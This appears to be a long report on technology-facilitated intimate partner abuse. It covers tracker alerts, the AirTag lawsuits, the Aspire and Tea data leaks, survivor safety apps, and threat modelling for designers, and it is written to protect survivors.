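The sound would probably come later than the alert. The tag starts checking for movement between 8 and 24 hours after separation, with every delay in that range equally likely. When she gets home at 6:00 p.m., an hour and a half of that 16-hour window has passed, so the chance that the tag has started checking is about 9%. By 8:00 the next morning it is about 97%, so she would most likely first hear the tag as she drove off. The sound must reach at least 60 phon at a distance of 25 centimetres in the open, about as loud as ordinary conversation, and a car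 seat would muffle it. After ten sounds or 20 seconds of movement, the tag stops checking for six hours.

An alert that arrives after several hours can end weeks of tracking, but it can't keep a single journey secret. This matters most to a woman travelling to a refuge, because one location report from the tracker outside the building is enough to reveal its address.

### False alarms and late alarms

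Apple and Google could make the alert faster, but that would cause more false alarms. Fortune (2022) quotes Apple as saying that people had received alerts after borrowing someone's keys or travelling in a car where a relative had left AirPods. Public transport can also cause false alarms, because strangers' tags travel with everyone on board. A friend giving someone a lift can trigger an alert if the friend has turned off Bluetooth, because the tag in the friend's pocket can't detect the friend's phone and may switch to separated mode.

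False alarms can frighten people and teach them to ignore real ones. Delano and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario they composed from reports of real cases. A student gets an alert and finds a tag in their backpack. A classmate says they dropped it there, and the student believes them. The classmate is in fact stalking the student, who does not know there is another tag in their car.

Alerts also come late, or not at all, for more ordinary technical reasons. Phones scan only from time to time to save battery, and both iOS and Android limit what apps can do in the background. Older phones may have weaker Bluetooth hardware. Wi-Fi and microwave ovens use the same radio band and can interfere. Phones also differ in which trackers they recognise, and some survivors don't have a smartphone. Someone may therefore be tracking a person whose phone shows no alert.

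The sound is meant to help people whose phones can't warn them, but it doesn't help those who can't hear it. Delano and colleagues want tags to flash and vibrate as well. The companies' draft recommends flashing and vibration but requires only the sound.

Replacing the single yes-or-no alert with several levels of warning could improve this trade-off. Delano and colleagues suggest scoring each tag on how long it has stayed close, how closely its movements match the user's, and whether it has appeared in private places such as the user's home. A tag seen once in a café would trigger a mild notice, and one that had followed the user from home to work to a shop would trigger an urgent warning. They would also let people choose how sensitive the alerts are, as the scanning app AirGuard already does with three settings. A woman who has just left a violent partner might accept a false alarm every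 week, while someone whose alerts mostly cause anxiety might want fewer.

### Documented cases

Apple received more than 40,000 reports of stalking with AirTags between April 2021 and April 2024, or about 1,100 a month, according to MacRumors, which cites the litigation. These reports are unconfirmed, and some may have had harmless causes like those Apple described. The figure also leaves out anyone who never found the tag, or who found it and didn't tell Apple.

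After Lauren Hughes, the lead plaintiff in the first large lawsuit, ended a three-month relationship, her ex-boyfriend called from blocked numbers and left threatening voicemails (Michigan Public, 2022). She moved to a hotel for her safety. She had just returned there in October 2021 when her phone warned her of an unknown AirTag. The Spokesman-Review's *Two women sue Apple, saying stalkers used AirTags to track them* (2022) reports that she tried to make the tag play a sound but heard it only once. She eventually found it in a wheel well of her car. After she moved to a new neighbourhood, the man posted a picture of a taco truck near her with the hashtag "#airt2.0".

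By the time Hughes got her alert, her ex-boyfriend could already have learned where she was staying. Other survivors say they got no alert. In *Oregon woman sues Apple over 'AirTag stalking claims*, Sellers (2026) describes a Medford woman, identified only as Jane Doe, who alleges that her ex-boyfriend taped an AirTag under her car. An inspection of the car on 6 January revealed it. According to AppleInsider's *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple* (2026), she says that Apple's safeguards failed and that she never received a warning.

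A survivor who suspects she is being tracked can also scan for tags herself. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that Tonya Harris, an Ohio sheriff who alleges that an ex-boyfriend stalked her in April and May 2022, downloaded Apple's Tracker Detect app and found an AirTag in her car.

Men are tracked this way too, and some cases end in death. The Washington Times (2022) reported that an Indiana woman was accused of using an AirTag to follow her boyfriend, whom she suspected of having an affair, and then running him over and killing him in June 2022.

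Many of these accounts are allegations in lawsuits, so they show how tracking can happen but not how often the alerts work. People have less reason to sue if the alerts worked quickly, and they can't sue over a tag they never found. The older cases also predate some improvements. In May 2024, Apple and Google announced support for unwanted-tracking alerts on both iOS and Android, and in January 2026 Apple released a new AirTag that it said had a longer range and was easier to find.

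### The lawsuits against Apple and Tile

Hughes and a second woman sued Apple in December 2022. They argued that the company had released the AirTag without adequate protection, despite warnings from advocacy groups that people would use it for surveillance. In their complaint, they called the $29 tag "the weapon of choice of stalkers and abusers" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2024).

Judge Vince Chhabria allowed the case to continue but was not persuaded by every plaintiff. One woman had received an alert on the day of a court hearing, then found a tag in her car and disabled it. A later alert led her to a second tag in her son's pencil bag. Courthouse News quotes the judge as saying "it seems like all the safety features worked for her". The technology did work in that she found both tags, but the alerts did not stop someone from planting the second one.

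In November 2024 the judge dismissed product liability claims from plaintiffs outside California, according to Law360's *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*. In March 2026 he refused to let the plaintiffs represent three nationwide classes of people who had allegedly been tracked, as Mealey's *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag 'Stalking' Victims Suing Apple* (2026) reports. According to MacRumors, he cited the differences between state laws and the individual nature of each stalking incident.

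The plaintiffs then had to sue separately. In *Apple Hit With Suits Over AirTag Stalking Risks, Again*, Field (2026) counted more than a dozen people who filed on one Friday in May, and MacRumors put the total at over 30 lawsuits. The Oregon woman sued in September, and AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026) reported another suit in late October.

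Tile has faced similar claims. Insurance Journal reported in March 2024 that the company was accused of doing too little to protect people from being stalked with its trackers, which connect to an Amazon Bluetooth network.

The new complaints against Apple rely partly on internal documents from the first case. MacRumors reports that the documents show Apple knew its safeguards would only "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use". Apple also acknowledged that it should have consulted domestic abuse organisations about its policy on unwanted tracking before selling the product. The first admission is less damaging than it sounds, because an alert can't prevent tracking. A phone can detect an unwanted tag only after the tag has followed someone for a while. The failure to consult is harder to excuse, since those organisations could have told Apple about shared cars, shared children and partners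 who live together.

A tag is useless for stalking without a network that keeps passing its location to the owner. Apple runs that network and can change how it works. Some readers of the MacRumors article thought the lawsuits absurd and compared Apple to a shop that sells a kitchen knife later used in a stabbing, but the shop has no further role after the sale. Whether Apple's continuing role makes it legally responsible is for the courts to decide.

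### When the tag belongs to the household

The alert works best when the abuser is away from the survivor. If a husband and wife live together, a tag he owns is near his phone much of the time, and it triggers no alerts while it is there. In another of Delano and colleagues' scenarios, a jealous partner somehow knows which friends the survivor has been visiting. The survivor eventually gets an alert and suspects that the tag is in the car, but can't find it. They need the car to visit their friends, and they can't pay a mechanic to search it without the partner finding out, because the partner controls the money.

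Sharing a tag causes a related problem. A couple who use the same car keys don't want an alert every time one of them drives, so a company may let them both register as owners, or let one of them silence alerts about a tag she trusts. This works if both people agreed freely. But a survivor whose partner insisted on the arrangement loses the warning, and knowing about the tag doesn't protect her, just as knowing about Life360 didn't protect Caitlin. Delano and colleagues don't reject sharing, but they recommend that alerts give information about every owner and that silenced alerts come back after a while so people can reconsider.

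They also suggest keeping a record of who looked up a tag's location and when, in a form the owner can't easily delete. A survivor could use it to show that her partner checked the tag eleven times while she was visiting her sister. The record would also need protection, because a partner who read it could learn about her movements.

A tag in a child's bag is harder to judge. A father may have good reasons to track his six-year-old, especially if she travels to school alone. But when she stays with her mother, the tag also shows him where the mother lives. In a third scenario from the threat model, a parent has fled to an apartment two towns away and meets their ex and the children at a playground. The parent arrives early and leaves late so that the ex won't see which bus they take. But the ex has planted a tag on one of the children, and uses it to find the apartment and pound on the door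 two days later.

A mother's phone can alert her to a tag in her daughter's bag, but the alert won't show whether the father put it there to watch the child or to find the mother. If the daughter has her own phone, the alert may appear there, and she may not understand it. Advice about tags should therefore mention toys and school bags as well as the survivor's own belongings.

### What happens after the alert

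A survivor who finds a tag will probably want to disable it immediately. Ledvina and colleagues require every tag to have a physical way to do this, such as removing the battery, so that the owner can't see where it goes next. But disabling a tag, like deleting a tracking app, may tip off the abuser, and destroying the tag may destroy evidence. Delano and colleagues want the instructions for disabling a tag to help people weigh these risks.

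Even receiving an alert can be dangerous if the abuser checks the survivor's phone. In another scenario, a survivor's partner works in technology and insists on access to the survivor's phone. An advocate tells the survivor about an app that scans for tags, but the survivor doesn't feel safe installing it because the partner would see it. Delano and colleagues suggest that viewing past alerts on another phone or computer might help someone in this situation.

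If a survivor can safely examine the tag, she can photograph its serial number before deciding what to do with it. The companies' draft also requires a way to look up partial contact details for the owner, such as the last four digits of a phone number, which may be enough for her to recognise her ex-husband's number. Delano and colleagues would show no more than two digits, to protect people who have lost their keys. With two digits, a stranger's number would match her ex-husband's about one time in a hundred, compared with one in ten thousand for four. Two digits would usually be enough to confirm a suspicion, but would be weaker evidence.

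The police can ask the company for the owner's full registered details. The draft recommends that companies keep these for at least 25 days after an owner removes a tag from an account, then delete them. A survivor may have good reason to leave the tag running while she plans with an advocate, but if her ex-husband removes it from his account, she may have less than a month to get the police to request his details.

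## When tools made for survivors expose them

To call for help, a panic-button app must already have the phone numbers of the people its user has chosen and the message she wants to send them, and it often sends her location too. An evidence diary holds photographs of injuries, and a doorbell camera films everyone who comes to the house. An abuser who got this information might learn more than he could from a family-tracking app, because much of it is about how the survivor is trying to get away from him.

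The abuser usually doesn't choose or install these tools himself. He is more likely to find the app on the survivor's phone, log in with a password he already knows, or benefit from a mistake by the company that runs it.

| Tool | What it may hold | Who else may see it | What an abuser could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic-button app | Emergency contacts, a prepared message, her location | Her contacts and the company | That she is asking for help, and where she is |
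| Journey-sharing app | Her route, destination and expected arrival | People following the journey, and anyone logged in to her account | Where she goes and when |
| Evidence diary | Photographs, recordings and dated notes | Anyone who can open her phone or its cloud backup | That she is preparing a case, and what she can prove |
| Home camera or doorbell | Video and sound, with times | Everyone with access to the account | When she is out and who visits |
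| Offender's GPS tag, sometimes paired with a device she carries | The offender's position, any exclusion zones and sometimes her position | The monitoring centre, the police and the court | Roughly where she lives |
| App where women warn one another about men | Proof of identity, posts and private messages | Other users and the company | What she said about him, and possibly her address |

Leaks from a panic-button app in 2020 and a dating-safety app in 2025 are well documented, and so is the way abusers get into ordinary accounts, as Mina's abuser did through her smartwatch. The risks below from emergency contacts, evidence diaries, cameras and GPS tags are mostly inferences from how those tools work.

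### Panic buttons and shared journeys

A journey-sharing app alerts a friend if a woman walking home doesn't reach the destination she entered. It can reveal her location to the wrong person if her contact list is out of date. Suppose she chose her husband as her emergency contact three years ago and has since left him. If a stranger frightens her and she presses the app's emergency button, the app will work as designed and send her husband a map of where she is.

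Removing him from the list solves this, but she has to remember that he is on it. His mother or a mutual friend may also be on it and might pass the message on.

Even a trustworthy contact can endanger a survivor by answering her alert with a phone call while the abuser is in the room. NNEDV advises survivors to agree with each contact beforehand on what an alert means and how to respond. It also warns that some apps send alerts as ordinary text messages, which an abuser can read in the survivor's sent messages.

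The alert may also fail. When NNEDV tested safety apps, several sent the wrong location or nothing at all. NNEDV therefore tells survivors to test an app with their contacts before relying on it, and notes that calling 911 may be quicker.

### An app disguised as a news feed

Some apps hide their purpose in case the abuser looks at the phone. Aspire News, from the American charity When Georgia Smiled, looks like an ordinary news app. Its help section lists services for survivors and lets the user send a distress message to people she trusts.

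The disguise works only on an abuser who hasn't heard of it. In 2015, readers asked the fact-checking site Snopes (2015) about a message going around Facebook that named the app, Aspire, and explained where to find its hidden features. *Mobile Apps for Victims and Survivors*, a directory on DomesticShelters.org, also describes Aspire's disguise as a news feed. It's hard to see how a charity could avoid this, because survivors can't install an app they've never heard of, and abusers can read the same publicity.

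The directory's website has a better approach for its own content, letting visitors save the site to their phone as a password-protected app with an icon and name they choose. An abuser then has no single disguise to look for, although he could still ask about an unfamiliar icon.

The Facebook message also wrongly claimed that pressing Aspire's button would alert the local authorities and shelters. The button sends a distress message to contacts the user has chosen. A survivor who believed the claim might have waited for police when the app had not alerted them.

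NNEDV warns that even if a survivor deletes the app after each use, the download can remain visible in backups and in her app store account. If her partner shares that account or regularly demands her phone, she would be safer looking for help on a device he has never been able to use.

### The recordings that Aspire left open

A survivor living with her abuser may have only a few minutes alone, so the Aspire app let users record a distress message in advance and send it later by pressing a button. The app kept these recordings in online storage that anyone with the web address could open, and researchers found more than 4,000 of them there on 24 June 2020, according to vpnMentor's *Data Breach Exposes Victims on Abuse Prevention App* (2020).

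The recordings dated back to September 2017, and users had added new ones as recently as the day before. In the samples the researchers played, women gave their full names and home addresses, described their emergencies and named their abusers. The details that would help a friend calling the police would also help anyone else looking for these women.

The researchers contacted the charity and Amazon, which hosted the recordings, and the charity secured them the same day. vpnMentor suggested ordinary precautions that could have prevented the exposure, such as requiring a login to download files and encrypting the recordings. The site's owner sells privacy software, so it has a commercial reason to publicise leaks, but the security editor of TechCrunch, a technology news site, independently confirmed this one.

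It is therefore well established that the recordings were exposed, but not that an abuser misused them. vpnMentor warned that women could face punishment from partners or retaliation from ex-partners if the recordings became public, but it reported no such case. An abuser would have needed to find the storage and then search thousands of recordings for one voice. A blackmailer would have had an easier task, since almost any recording would do.

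### Evidence diaries

An evidence diary lets a survivor keep dated notes, photographs and recordings that might support a police report or a court application. An abuser who finds one learns that she may be preparing a case against him. He may also be able to see what evidence she has, and then delete it, prepare his own account or punish her.

If the diary stores its entries only on her phone, he can destroy them by smashing it. Copies on a company's server would survive, but anyone who knows her password may be able to read them. A password on the diary doesn't necessarily protect the photographs, because pictures taken with the phone's ordinary camera may also go to a cloud library that the whole family uses. They can then reach a second device, as Amy's messages reached the iPad under the sofa.

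The abuser's lawyer may also ask the company for her records. *Safety in a Mobile World*, an NNEDV guide to choosing apps, explains that many companies promise to release information when they receive a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. A lawyer can often issue one without a judge's order. When a company isn't legally required to answer a request, the guide recommends that it refer the request to the user, so that she keeps control of her information.

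Encryption that only the survivor can unlock would reduce this risk, because the company would have nothing readable to hand over. But if she forgot the password, nobody could recover the evidence. A survivor who expects to go to court could ask an advocate to keep a second copy.

### Cameras fitted for protection

A camera by the front door can record an abuser breaking a court order, and its alerts can let the survivor call the police before she opens the door. When it senses movement, a typical camera uploads a clip to the manufacturer's server and notifies everyone with access to the account.

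If the couple bought the camera together, the husband may keep his access after he moves out. He could see when his wife leaves for work, who visits her in the evening and whether the children are at home. If the camera records sound, he might hear her talking to a police officer on the doorstep. He could also delete the clip she most needs, the one of his own visit.

Removing him from the account would tip him off, as would turning off location sharing. A new camera on a new account avoids some of this if she sets it up with an email address and password he has never known. Where the camera points also matters. One facing the street records him arriving, while one in the living room records mostly her and would reveal far more if he ever got into the account.

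### Exclusion zones and paired GPS tags

Courts in some countries order offenders to wear a GPS ankle tag and may ban them from an *exclusion zone*, such as the area around a survivor's home. If an offender enters the zone, the tag alerts a monitoring centre, which can warn the survivor or send the police. The offender has to know where the zone is to stay out of it. If the survivor has moved to an address he doesn't know, he can use the zone to narrow down where she lives.

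If the zone is a circle with a 2-kilometre radius and her home is at the centre, he can work out almost exactly where she lives. If officials move the circle so that her home is somewhere else inside it, he has to consider about 12.6 square kilometres, which in a city could hold tens of thousands of people.

This protection gives her less warning. If the circle were centred on her home, a man driving straight there at 30 kilometres an hour would take four minutes to reach her after crossing the boundary. If officials moved the circle by 1.5 kilometres, he could come within 500 metres of her home before setting off the alert, and then reach her in one minute. A circle with a radius of 3.5 kilometres would restore the four minutes, but it would cover three times as much ground. He would set off the alert more often on ordinary journeys, and a court might think the larger circle too restrictive.

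Some systems also give the survivor a device to carry, and the centre compares her position with his. This protects her wherever she goes, and he doesn't need a map of a zone around her new home. But if his tag buzzes whenever she is near, he learns that she is close by. Alerting only her and the police would avoid this, but he may have come near her by accident, and someone has to tell him to leave.

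This matters little if he already knows where she lives, as many ex-partners do. But it is a serious concern for someone who has moved to get away, so she or her advocate should see the proposed zone before the court shows it to him.

### The Tea breach

Tea Dating Advice is an American app, founded in 2023, where women share information about men they are dating. Users could check whether a man was married or a registered sex offender, search for other uses of his photographs, and mark him as a "red flag" or a "green flag". In July 2025 it reached the top of the US app charts. Michigan Public reported that the company claimed to have more than 6.2 million women users.

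Sally, interviewed for the BBC's *My ex stalked me, so I joined a 'dating safety' app*, had an ex-boyfriend who turned up at her workplace and her friends' houses until she moved. She joined Tea when she started dating again, but found it "gossip-y" and thought some of the information was unreliable.

Tea didn't admit men, and new users sent a selfie or a photo of an identity document for verification. The company was supposed to delete these images immediately, but it kept many of them.

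Tea Dating Advice's *Notice of a Data Breach* reports that someone got into the company's stored verification records on or around 24 July 2025, and that the company learned of it the next day. 404 Media reported in *Women Dating Safety App 'Tea' Breached, Users' IDs Posted to 4chan* that users of the anonymous message board 4chan said they had found an exposed database and were posting its contents. The programmer Simon Willison blamed an unprotected storage bucket, so the cause seems to have been much the same as at Aspire five years earlier.

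About 72,000 images leaked. According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), 13,000 were selfies or photos of identity documents, and the other 59,000 came from posts, comments and direct messages. The company said the breach affected only women who had joined before February 2024, and that no email addresses or phone numbers had leaked.

When someone takes a photograph, their phone can save the coordinates of the place in the image file. The coordinates aren't visible in the picture, but software can read them. An online service can delete them when the photograph is uploaded. Willison pointed out in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak* that many of the leaked photographs still contained location data, so Tea apparently had not always deleted it. A woman taking a selfie to verify her account is quite likely to be at home, so the coordinates could reveal where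 she lives.

Within days, two maps with 33,000 pins appeared on social media. Sally zoomed in and found her exact address. The pin didn't include her name, but she was afraid that her ex-boyfriend, who hadn't known where she lived or worked, could now find out. Google deleted the maps after the BBC alerted it.

The maps are not a reliable list of 33,000 homes. The New York Times could not verify the locations, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tea app fallout worsens as leaked selfies used in rating site*. There were also far more pins than verification images, so if the pins came from the leak, many probably came from photographs in posts and messages, which could show a restaurant or a man's profile picture. But Sally's pin was accurate. The original files would have been more dangerous than the maps, because a single file could contain a woman's face and her location.

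Strangers used the Tea leak to humiliate the women in it. One website showed two selfies at a time, asked visitors which they preferred, and published a "top 50" and a "bottom 50". The BBC also found more than ten Telegram groups named after Tea where men shared sexual images of women, some apparently made with AI, along with the women's social media names. A lawyer for one Tea user said she had suffered immense online abuse.

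A second security failure then came to light. Kasra Rahjerdi, an independent security researcher, had found a way to read more than a million private messages, some only a week old. 404 Media's *A Second Tea Breach Reveals Users’ DMs About Abortions and Cheating* reported that women had discussed abortions and cheating partners in them and exchanged phone numbers. Although Tea encouraged anonymous screen names, the reporters easily identified some of the women from their messages.

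For a survivor, these messages could be more dangerous than a leaked selfie. In many of them, women accused men by name, so an abuser who obtained the messages could have learned what his ex-partner was telling others about him. Reporters contacted Tea on a Saturday, and the company switched off direct messages the following Monday, according to 404 Media's *Tea App Turns Off DMs After Exposing Messages About Abortions, Cheating*.

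Tea began sending letters to affected users on 28 August, five weeks after the first breach. Its filing in the State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* lists 4,244 affected people. This is much lower than the number of leaked selfies and identity documents, probably because the law on such notices covers names linked to details like a driving licence number, not faces alone. Some women whose selfies leaked may therefore have received no letter.

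The letter did not mention location data. It offered two years of free identity monitoring, which helps against fraud but not against a stalker. To enrol, a woman had to enter her home address, phone number and Social Security number on another company's website.

More than ten women filed class actions. One complaint, quoted in MLex's *Tea dating app sued over data breach in US lawsuit* (2025), described internet users who claimed to have mapped Tea's users from the leaked images. Some plaintiffs also sued X for allegedly making the breach worse but dropped that claim in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Tea Dating Advice Data Breach Victims Drop Claim Against X Corp* (2025) reported. In January 2026 Tea asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the women were relying on speculative future harm, according to MLex's *Tea dating app moves to dismiss amended privacy complaint related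 to breach* (2026).

The argument that harm from a leak is speculative is stronger for a licence number than for an address. A woman who is being stalked has to act before she knows whether her ex-partner will find her. Sally told the BBC that she was moving in with loved ones to feel safe, so the leak had already disrupted her life even if he never looked at the map.

Apple removed Tea and TeaOnHer, a similar app for men, from its App Store on 21 October 2025. MacRumors' *Apple Removes Tea Dating Apps Over Privacy Violations and User Complaints* (2025) reported that Apple cited moderation and privacy failures and too many complaints, including some about users sharing minors' personal information. Tea later relaunched through a website and added AI features to its Android app, but Global Dating Insights' *Tea App Relaunches With New AI Tools* reported that it was still missing from Apple's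 store.

These reports document that the leak exposed Tea's users and that strangers harassed them. None describes an abusive ex-partner who used the leak to find a woman, but such a case could easily stay hidden, because a survivor whose ex turns up at her door may never learn how he got the address.

Tea had good reason to check identities, because without a check a man could have joined under a woman's name and read what his ex-partner had posted. But the company didn't need to keep the images once it had approved an account. Fortune quotes advice that companies should look for ways to verify people that don't require identity documents, and securely discard verification data afterwards. If Tea had done this, the attackers would have found far fewer faces and licence numbers, although the private messages would still have been there.

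### Choosing an app

NNEDV suggests questions for survivors to ask before relying on an app, starting with who made it. *Safety in a Mobile World* recommends apps from organisations that understand domestic violence, or from developers who worked with them, because others may give dangerous advice. The guide gives the example of an app that suggests telling the abuser that the survivor is recording him.

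A survivor should check whether a password protects the app and whether its makers warn her, preferably before she downloads it, that the abuser might find it on her phone. If the app needs her location only to list nearby services, she can turn location on for the search and off afterwards.

She should also check what information the app requires. Even an age and a postcode can identify someone when combined with other details. If an app requires information it doesn't need, NNEDV advises choosing a different one. It also encourages survivors to talk to an advocate, since an app can't stop someone else's violence.

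NNEDV's *Considerations for App Developers* (2015) gives similar advice. It recommends extra protection for any survivor data stored away from the phone, and suggests adding security questions or a second login step to the password. An ex-partner often knows the true answers to such questions, so a survivor would have to invent hers. The guide does tell developers to warn users against answers that someone else could guess.

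Asking these questions would have revealed some of the problems with Tea, which required a photo of a woman's face or an identity document before she could use it. Aspire would have been harder to judge, because it came from a charity set up to help survivors and a user couldn't have seen from the screen that strangers were able to open her recording. A survivor can't inspect a company's server, so her best protection against a leak is to give the app as little information as possible. For example, if she is recording a message for a sister who already knows her address, she could say "Call the police and send them to my house" without stating the address.

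### What researchers have measured

Several teams have surveyed apps for survivors, mainly to find out what they offer. *The use of mobile phone applications to enhance personal safety* examined the features and user ratings of apps in the UK Apple and Google stores. The search, in May 2021, returned 503 results, and two reviewers excluded 332 for reasons such as being unavailable in the UK. Rahman, Usmani and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Apps to Prevent Violence Against Women and Girls (VAWG)*, searched in several languages in spring 2024 to see where such apps came from and how their features had changed.

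*Smartphone Apps for Domestic Violence Prevention* (Sumra, Asghar and colleagues, 2023) drew on sources including developers' own descriptions, research articles, blogs and news reports from 2012 to 2022. *Mobile Phone Apps for Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Prevention and Response* (Draughon Moret, Todd and colleagues, 2022) counted free apps and assessed their quality. But its app store searches date from 2016, so many of those apps had probably changed or disappeared by publication.

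Reviews like these can help an advocate find an app with a panic button or a list of shelters, but they are much less useful for judging security. No developer would write in a store description that its recordings were open to the public, and users can't rate a fault they don't know about. Researchers discovered Aspire's recordings by chance while scanning the web for unsecured systems. To learn whether Aspire was unusual, someone would have to install a large sample of survivor apps, record what each one sends and check who can retrieve it. Feal and colleagues examined data sharing by parental-control apps, and survivor apps deserve at least as much scrutiny.

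Some evidence suggests that survivors and women at risk like these tools. *Women’s experiences of safety apps for sexualized violence*, a review of earlier research, describes a prototype that helped college women think through their options in a violent relationship. Women who tried it liked getting personalised information privately and without judgement. Another project, an app for mothers who had experienced partner violence, drew on input from eight survivors and 16 hospital staff. Feedback like this helps designers improve an app, but it can't establish whether using the app made anyone safer.

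People uploaded as many as ten recordings to Aspire on some days, which suggests they need a quick way to call for help. But these usage figures don't show how often a contact received a message or whether anyone came.

None of these reviews set out to measure whether an app reduced violence or brought help sooner. A study of those outcomes would have to compare survivors who used an app with similar survivors who had other support, and follow both groups for months. It would also have to count the times an abuser found the app. If researchers asked only about help, a tool that brought help to nine women and led to an assault on a tenth would look like a success. Without such results for a particular app, a survivor choosing between two apps that can both alert her sister has good reason to pick the one that stores less information.

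## Threat modelling when the attacker is a partner

A *threat model* is a written account of who might attack a system, what access they have, what they want and what would stop them. Designers usually write one before releasing a product, when changes are still easy to make. Delano and colleagues wrote theirs for Bluetooth trackers, but the method also suits simpler features.

Suppose a company wants its maps app to let users share their live location with a trusted contact. A woman could use it so her sister can follow her journey home, but her husband could also insist on being the trusted contact. The designers need settings that work in both situations.

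### What ordinary threat modelling assumes

A textbook by the security engineer Adam Shostack reduces threat modelling to four questions. A team asks what it is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether it did a decent job of the analysis. *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021) adapts these questions for abusive relationships.

Many teams answer the second question with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and escalation of privilege. *Threat Me Right* (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, 2025) explains that teams may then score each threat from 1 to 10 on five measures, including the damage it could do and how many users it would affect. The total shows how serious the threat is.

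For the location feature, STRIDE would lead the team to stop strangers from logging in as the sister, reading stored locations or crashing the service. Those protections are worth having, but they don't affect the husband, because the app recognises him as an approved contact and shows him the map. Scoring may not help either, because a threat that seems to affect few users gets a low total. PenzeyMoog and Slakoff (2021), in *As Technology Evolves, so Does Domestic Violence*, object that technologists call such harms "edge cases" as an excuse to ignore them.

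Security designers usually assume the attacker is an outsider who has to break in. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) explains why protections against outsiders fail against partners and relatives.

| What designers often assume | What a partner may be able to do |
|---|---|
| Only the user knows her password and the answers to her security questions | Remember the answers, or force her to reveal the password |
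| A code sent to her phone proves that she is the one logging in | Read the code on her locked screen |
| The person who owns the account is the person who uses it | Pay the bill and see data about everyone on the plan |
| An attacker gives up when the effort exceeds the reward | Keep trying for months out of jealousy or a wish for control |
| The user can safely lock an attacker out | Confront her at home when his access stops |

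Even a fingerprint lock may not keep a partner out. Levy and Schneier mention a woman who unlocked her husband's phone by placing his hand on the sensor while he slept. Schneier also recalls opening a four-digit padlock at home as a child by trying the combinations. Trying all 10,000 at three seconds each takes a little over eight hours. A burglar wouldn't stay that long, but someone who lives in the house might spend that much time, including a suspicious husband trying to unlock his wife's phone.

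Researchers long overlooked abusive partners as attackers. Slupska reviewed 40 papers on smart home security, which between them considered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat but almost entirely left out domestic abusers. According to Slupska and Tanczer, the only paper that explicitly discussed partner violence played down the risk and left people to protect themselves. Security specialists study "insider threats" from people with legitimate access, but they nearly always mean a company's employees.

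### The interface-bound adversary

Much of the evidence about this attacker comes from the New York study by Freed and colleagues. They held 11 focus groups, three of them in Spanish, with survivors recruited at the city's five Family Justice Centers, which offer legal, housing and other help. They also interviewed case workers, social workers, lawyers and police officers individually. From about 1,000 pages of transcripts, they identified 27 types of attack.

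In many of these attacks, the abuser logged in as the user would, then did harm through the product's ordinary screens and settings. The researchers called this kind of attacker a "UI-bound adversary", or *interface-bound adversary*. One survivor kept a journal of the abuse on her device. Her abuser said the device needed an update, forced her to give him the password and deleted the journal. Another abuser took over a woman's Facebook account, and she couldn't get back in because the login codes, a security feature meant to keep intruders out, went to a phone number he controlled.

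All the survivors in the study were women, and nearly all had left their abusers, so the study may have missed methods common among couples who still live together. The model may also underestimate some abusers. *Spy oT*, a University of Cambridge presentation, asks whether the interface limits abusers or enables them, and what highly skilled abusers attempt. A team with little time should still start with what someone could do in five minutes with an unlocked phone, since this is what survivors most often describe.

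Freed and colleagues suggested that software might detect when the person using an account was behaving unlike its owner. They also suggested a second password that would open a harmless version of the phone's contents, although an abuser who knew about this feature could demand both passwords. Finally, they proposed safety reviews, in which an engineer takes the abuser's point of view and looks for ways to harm someone with each new feature. Their example was an app that displays the user's recent locations on its welcome page. Removing the list would deny an abuser valuable information with very little inconvenience to ordinary users.

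### Methods for finding misuse at home

Slupska and Tanczer tried their version of threat modelling on an imaginary smart lock opened with a phone. They listed its parts and what each user could do. An "owner" could see who had come and gone and invite or remove people, while a "guest" could only open and lock the door. They then compared these powers with known kinds of abuse, including account takeover and *gaslighting*, which means making someone doubt their own memory or sanity.

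Slupska and Tanczer identified eight ways to abuse a hypothetical lock. For example, a husband could remove his wife's access and shut her out of the house, or unlock the door just before she got home so that she thought she had forgotten to lock it. They proposed 19 countermeasures but acknowledged that one hypothetical product couldn't show whether their model was complete.

In *Abuse Vectors*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) started from reports of misuse instead. They ran 25,000 Google searches about using smart devices to spy on or harass people, which returned about 70,000 different web pages. They used software to filter out many of the irrelevant pages, then read a sample of the rest and found 162 that described or discussed this kind of abuse. Those pages mentioned 32 types of device, from doorbells to kettles.

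They sorted the abuse into four classes, which a team can tell apart by answering up to three questions. If the survivor doesn't know that the device is there, the abuse is *covert spying*. If she knows about it but the abuser has no right to use it, it is *unauthorised access*. If he owns or shares the device, it is *intended use* when he exploits the device's main function and *repurposing* when he exploits a secondary one.

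The classes need different remedies. An ex-husband who can still see a woman's location months after moving out has something like unauthorised access, and the company could solve this by making his access expire. But if a woman shares her location with her husband because he threatens her, that is closer to intended use, and engineers have no fault to fix because the feature is working as designed. Stephenson and colleagues thought intended use might be the hardest class to tackle.

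Turk and colleagues offer a checklist called HARMS, which stands for harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. They applied HARMS and STRIDE to a smart speaker. With HARMS, they noticed that an abuser could give his partner a child's account and impose parental controls on her, or change her calendar so that she missed appointments. With STRIDE, they noticed that someone could disconnect the mute button inside the speaker. The two sets of problems overlapped, but each included some that the other lacked. The same researchers did both analyses, so the comparison doesn't show how well other teams would do with HARMS.

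PenzeyMoog and Slakoff recommend *abuse testing*, in which the team tries to misuse a working product or prototype before release. The team first studies complaints about similar products and, if possible, consults survivors. It then invents two characters, an abuser and a survivor, and uses the product as each would. PenzeyMoog and Slakoff accept role-play here because few abusers would volunteer as testers, and asking someone in crisis to test a product would be ethically doubtful.

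Role-play depends on what the designers can imagine, and people without experience of abuse may miss its most serious risks. Gallardo, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Security Strategies and Usability Problems in IPV and Stalking Contexts*, asked nine iPhone users how they would help a friend whose partner might have put spyware on her phone. Two suggested that she leave him, but none mentioned that removing the app might make him more dangerous. Designers might miss the same risk, so they should have advocates or survivors check their scenarios.

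### Working through the location feature

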